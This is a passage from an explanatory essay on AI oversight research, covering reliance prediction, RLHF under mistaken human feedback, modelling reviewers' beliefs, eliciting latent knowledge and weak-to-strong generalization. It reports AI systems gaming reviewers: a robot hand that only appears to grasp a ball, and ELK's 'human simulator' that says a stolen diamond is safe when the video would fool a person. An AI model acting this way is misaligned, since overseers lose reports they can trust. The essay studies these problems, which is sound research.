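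The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained on problems with one checkable answer. On items where people were deeply split, the reasoning models predicted the split less accurately than the ordinary models in 82% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. Training on questions with a single right answer may make a model worse at accounting for why people would answer differently.

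An annotator who disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong, since a minority can be right and some questions have no right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses two definitions of an annotator's error, one that counts any label that differs from the consensus and one that counts only labels the annotator later rejects. The study relates errors to features of the item and the annotator after the fact, but the choice of definition also affects any attempt to predict errors.

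The other task is predicting when people will rely on an AI system's answer. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on 83 to 90% of the answers that sounded certain, depending on the subject, and on 6 to 15% of those that sounded doubtful. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same choice to open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all now old.

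In the main comparison, the best model was Mistral Small. Its predictions of people's rates of reliance were off by 22.5 points on average, and its predictions of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6. Qwen2.5 72B put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its predicted rates were off by 31 points.

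Even an accurate forecast of reliance would be only part of what an overseer needs, because relying on a right answer is not a mistake. The share of a model's answers that are wrong and get past a reviewer is

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer accepts 80% of its wrong answers, 4% of all its answers will be errors that the reviewer approves. The reliance experiment can't tell us how often reviewers accept wrong answers, because it measured how often people accept answers in general. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to record what reviewers do with answers known to be wrong.

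## Learning from feedback when the reviewer is mistaken

A reviewer's mistake can do more harm if an AI system learns from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. If they approve of something because they have misunderstood it, the system learns to do more of it.

People tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the one that looked closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

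That solution works when developers know what the reviewers can't see, but showing reviewers more won't help when they misjudge what they can already see. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can misjudge difficult work even when they have all the information and plenty of time.

### Crediting what the reviewer thought she saw

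*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes keeping the mistaken feedback but applying it to the behaviour the reviewer thought she saw. If she approved because she thought a robot hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping.

Their theory describes each behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball", and gives each feature a strength. The reviewer likes or dislikes each feature to some degree, which is its value to her. What a behaviour is really worth to her is

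true worth = Σ actual strength × value

but she can only judge what she believes happened:

feedback = Σ believed strength × value

Both equations contain the same values, so someone who knows the reviewer's feedback and beliefs can work out those values from the second equation and use them in the first.

Suppose the only features that matter are grasping the ball and knocking over a cup, and each is either present (1) or absent (0).

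| What happened | What the reviewer believes | Her score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand stops in front of the ball | It grasped the ball | 10 | 0 |
| The hand grasps the ball and knocks over the cup | The same | 4 | 4 |
| The hand grasps the ball behind a box | It missed the ball | 0 | 10 |

The first score shows that a grasp is worth 10 to her. The second shows that knocking over the cup is worth 4 − 10 = −6. The last column applies these values to what happened. Training directly on her scores would make the hand prefer the fake grasp to both real ones.

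### When feedback reveals her values

This correction fails if the reviewer never notices a feature. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, she reviews four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her scores would be the same whether a flaw was worth −8 or +8 to her. A system inferring her values from those scores could conclude that she likes security flaws.

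Adding one piece of code whose flaw the reviewer does notice solves the problem. Suppose she gives 5 to the code with the hidden flaw, which she believes is valid, and −3 to similar code with a visible flaw. Then she values valid code at 5, and a flaw changes that value by −3 − 5 = −8. The code she scored 5 is therefore really worth −3 to her. The system can now allow for its flaw, even though she still hasn't found it.

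Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The feedback is enough if one can get the actual features of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations of features the reviewer has believed she saw. She can be wrong about some cases, but she has to recognise each kind of problem sometimes.

Knowing something about the reviewer's values in advance can make up for missing feedback. In another example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button, but the reviewer can't tell some positions from their mirror images. We therefore can't tell from her feedback whether she likes a press in one position and equally dislikes it in the mirror image. If we know she values mirror images equally, we can rule this out, and her feedback is then enough to identify her values.

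### Using an approximate model of her beliefs

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, but Lang and Forré show that a system can use a different set, as long as that set can express every value and belief that the reviewer's features can. For example, the system might have separate features for grasping from the left and grasping from the right, while the reviewer thinks only of grasping. This works because the reviewer's feature is the sum of the system's two. However, the system then has more values to learn, so it may need more varied feedback.

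The system's features can differ from the reviewer's, but it still has to be right about her beliefs. Suppose a grasp is worth 10 to her, but she gives a score of 5 because she is only half convinced that the hand has grasped the ball. A system that assumes she is fully convinced will infer that a grasp is worth only 5 to her. Lang and Forré leave it to future work to calculate how much harm such errors do.

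They suggest that a capable AI model could supply the features. Its internal values as it reads a full record of what happened would represent the actual features. A second set of internal values would represent what the reviewer believes. Researchers would train a linear probe to predict her feedback from the second set, then apply the same weights to the first. Lang and Forré propose three ways to get the second set:

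- show the model only what the reviewer saw, which suits cases where the missing information is not in the video at all;
- tell the model to think about the input like a typical human evaluator;
- use a less capable version of the model from earlier in its training.

They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal, and they didn't test it. Experiments on simulated students give reasons to doubt it. Telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student barely changed its answers, and weaker models often make different mistakes than people do. A prompt might also change what a model writes without changing the internal values that the probe uses.

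The theory makes other assumptions that could fail. It assumes that the values a reviewer places on separate features can be added together, but she might accept a robot that is slow or one that is noisy and reject one that is both. It also assumes that she gives numerical scores, while RLHF often relies on comparisons, which contain less information. Finally, it assumes that the model knows what happened, because the model can't correct the reviewer's score if it also mistakes the fake grasp for a real one.

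A wrong model of the reviewer's beliefs can also do harm when the reviewer is right. Suppose she scores a grasp 0 because the hand crushed the ball. A system that assumes she didn't see the grasp will treat her valid criticism as a misunderstanding and reward the behaviour she objected to.

### What is true and what a person would conclude

Correcting feedback in this way requires a model to predict both what happened and what a person would believe. When asked what happened, the model could answer with either prediction.

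*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Under some plans, the diamond would be gone but the camera would still show it because it had been tampered with. To predict that video, the system presumably needs information about the tampering, so the researchers want to train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

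People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. The report describes two kinds of system that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the system's own information about the world into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

If all the training answers are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator behave identically in training, so developers can't tell from the data which one they have. But if people get, say, 10 of 1,000 training questions wrong, the direct translator will match 990 of their answers, while the human simulator can match all 1,000. Training will therefore favour the human simulator, which will later report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person.

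The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, but a diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards systems whose answers depend on what is really happening. More recently, Friedl and four co-authors (2026) formally defined the problem of training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly.

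A model that predicts human error well could be either a direct translator, which reports what it knows, or a human simulator, which reports what a human would think, so this ability doesn't make its reports honest. The model could also use the same knowledge to mislead reviewers. A developer who wants to correct mistaken feedback needs the model to predict both the right answer and the reviewer's answer, and has to know which one the model is giving.

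### Do strong models copy weak supervisors' mistakes?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and are now old.

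The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one, the student, recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

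Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the part of RLHF that learns from reviewers.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. Both can be right in at most 70% of cases, so the student repeats a mistake in at least 10% of cases, or at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, students' accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they learned the supervisor's errors.

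Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by giving weight to the student's own answers during training. EleutherAI, a research group, explains that the simplest version of this method amounts to averaging the two models' answers:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's answer + α × student's answer

If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student judges it true, and α is 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which still favors the student's answer. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method depends on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the supervisor, because it also strengthens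 the student's confident mistakes.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic when the supervisors are human. Their student models had not learned to predict the errors of small language models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for such models to copy. The researchers suggest checking this by having third-graders supervise a strong model.

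Later theory supports the warning. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier research in which a strong model improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how much this can matter for a simple student that learns linearly. In both versions of their example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent the supervisors' largest errors and 6 if it can. Developers can't tell how much a student will gain from its supervisors by using only examples without correct answers, so they need at least some correct answers.

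A model that predicts people's mistakes well can presumably represent them, so if Li and Cai's result carries over to language models, it would be more likely to inherit those mistakes. But it might still avoid them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations for students' success other than an inability to represent the errors, including methods that discourage a close fit to the labels and stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors.

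Other researchers have tried to select reliable labels or answers. Burns and colleagues had kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, with about 60% right. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a predictor to estimate from the supervisor's internal values whether each label is right, then trains the student on the labels rated likely to be right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that it also matters whether the student can already answer the question. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) addresses systematic biases in supervisors and data, and retrains the student on the examples the student is most confident about.

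Predicting a supervisor's mistakes is easier when the supervisor is a language model, because researchers can read its internal values. With a human reviewer, a predictor has to rely on the case, the reviewer's answer and any record of earlier judgements. The routers that Shi and colleagues tested had similar information about people and rarely did better than always trusting whichever side was more accurate.
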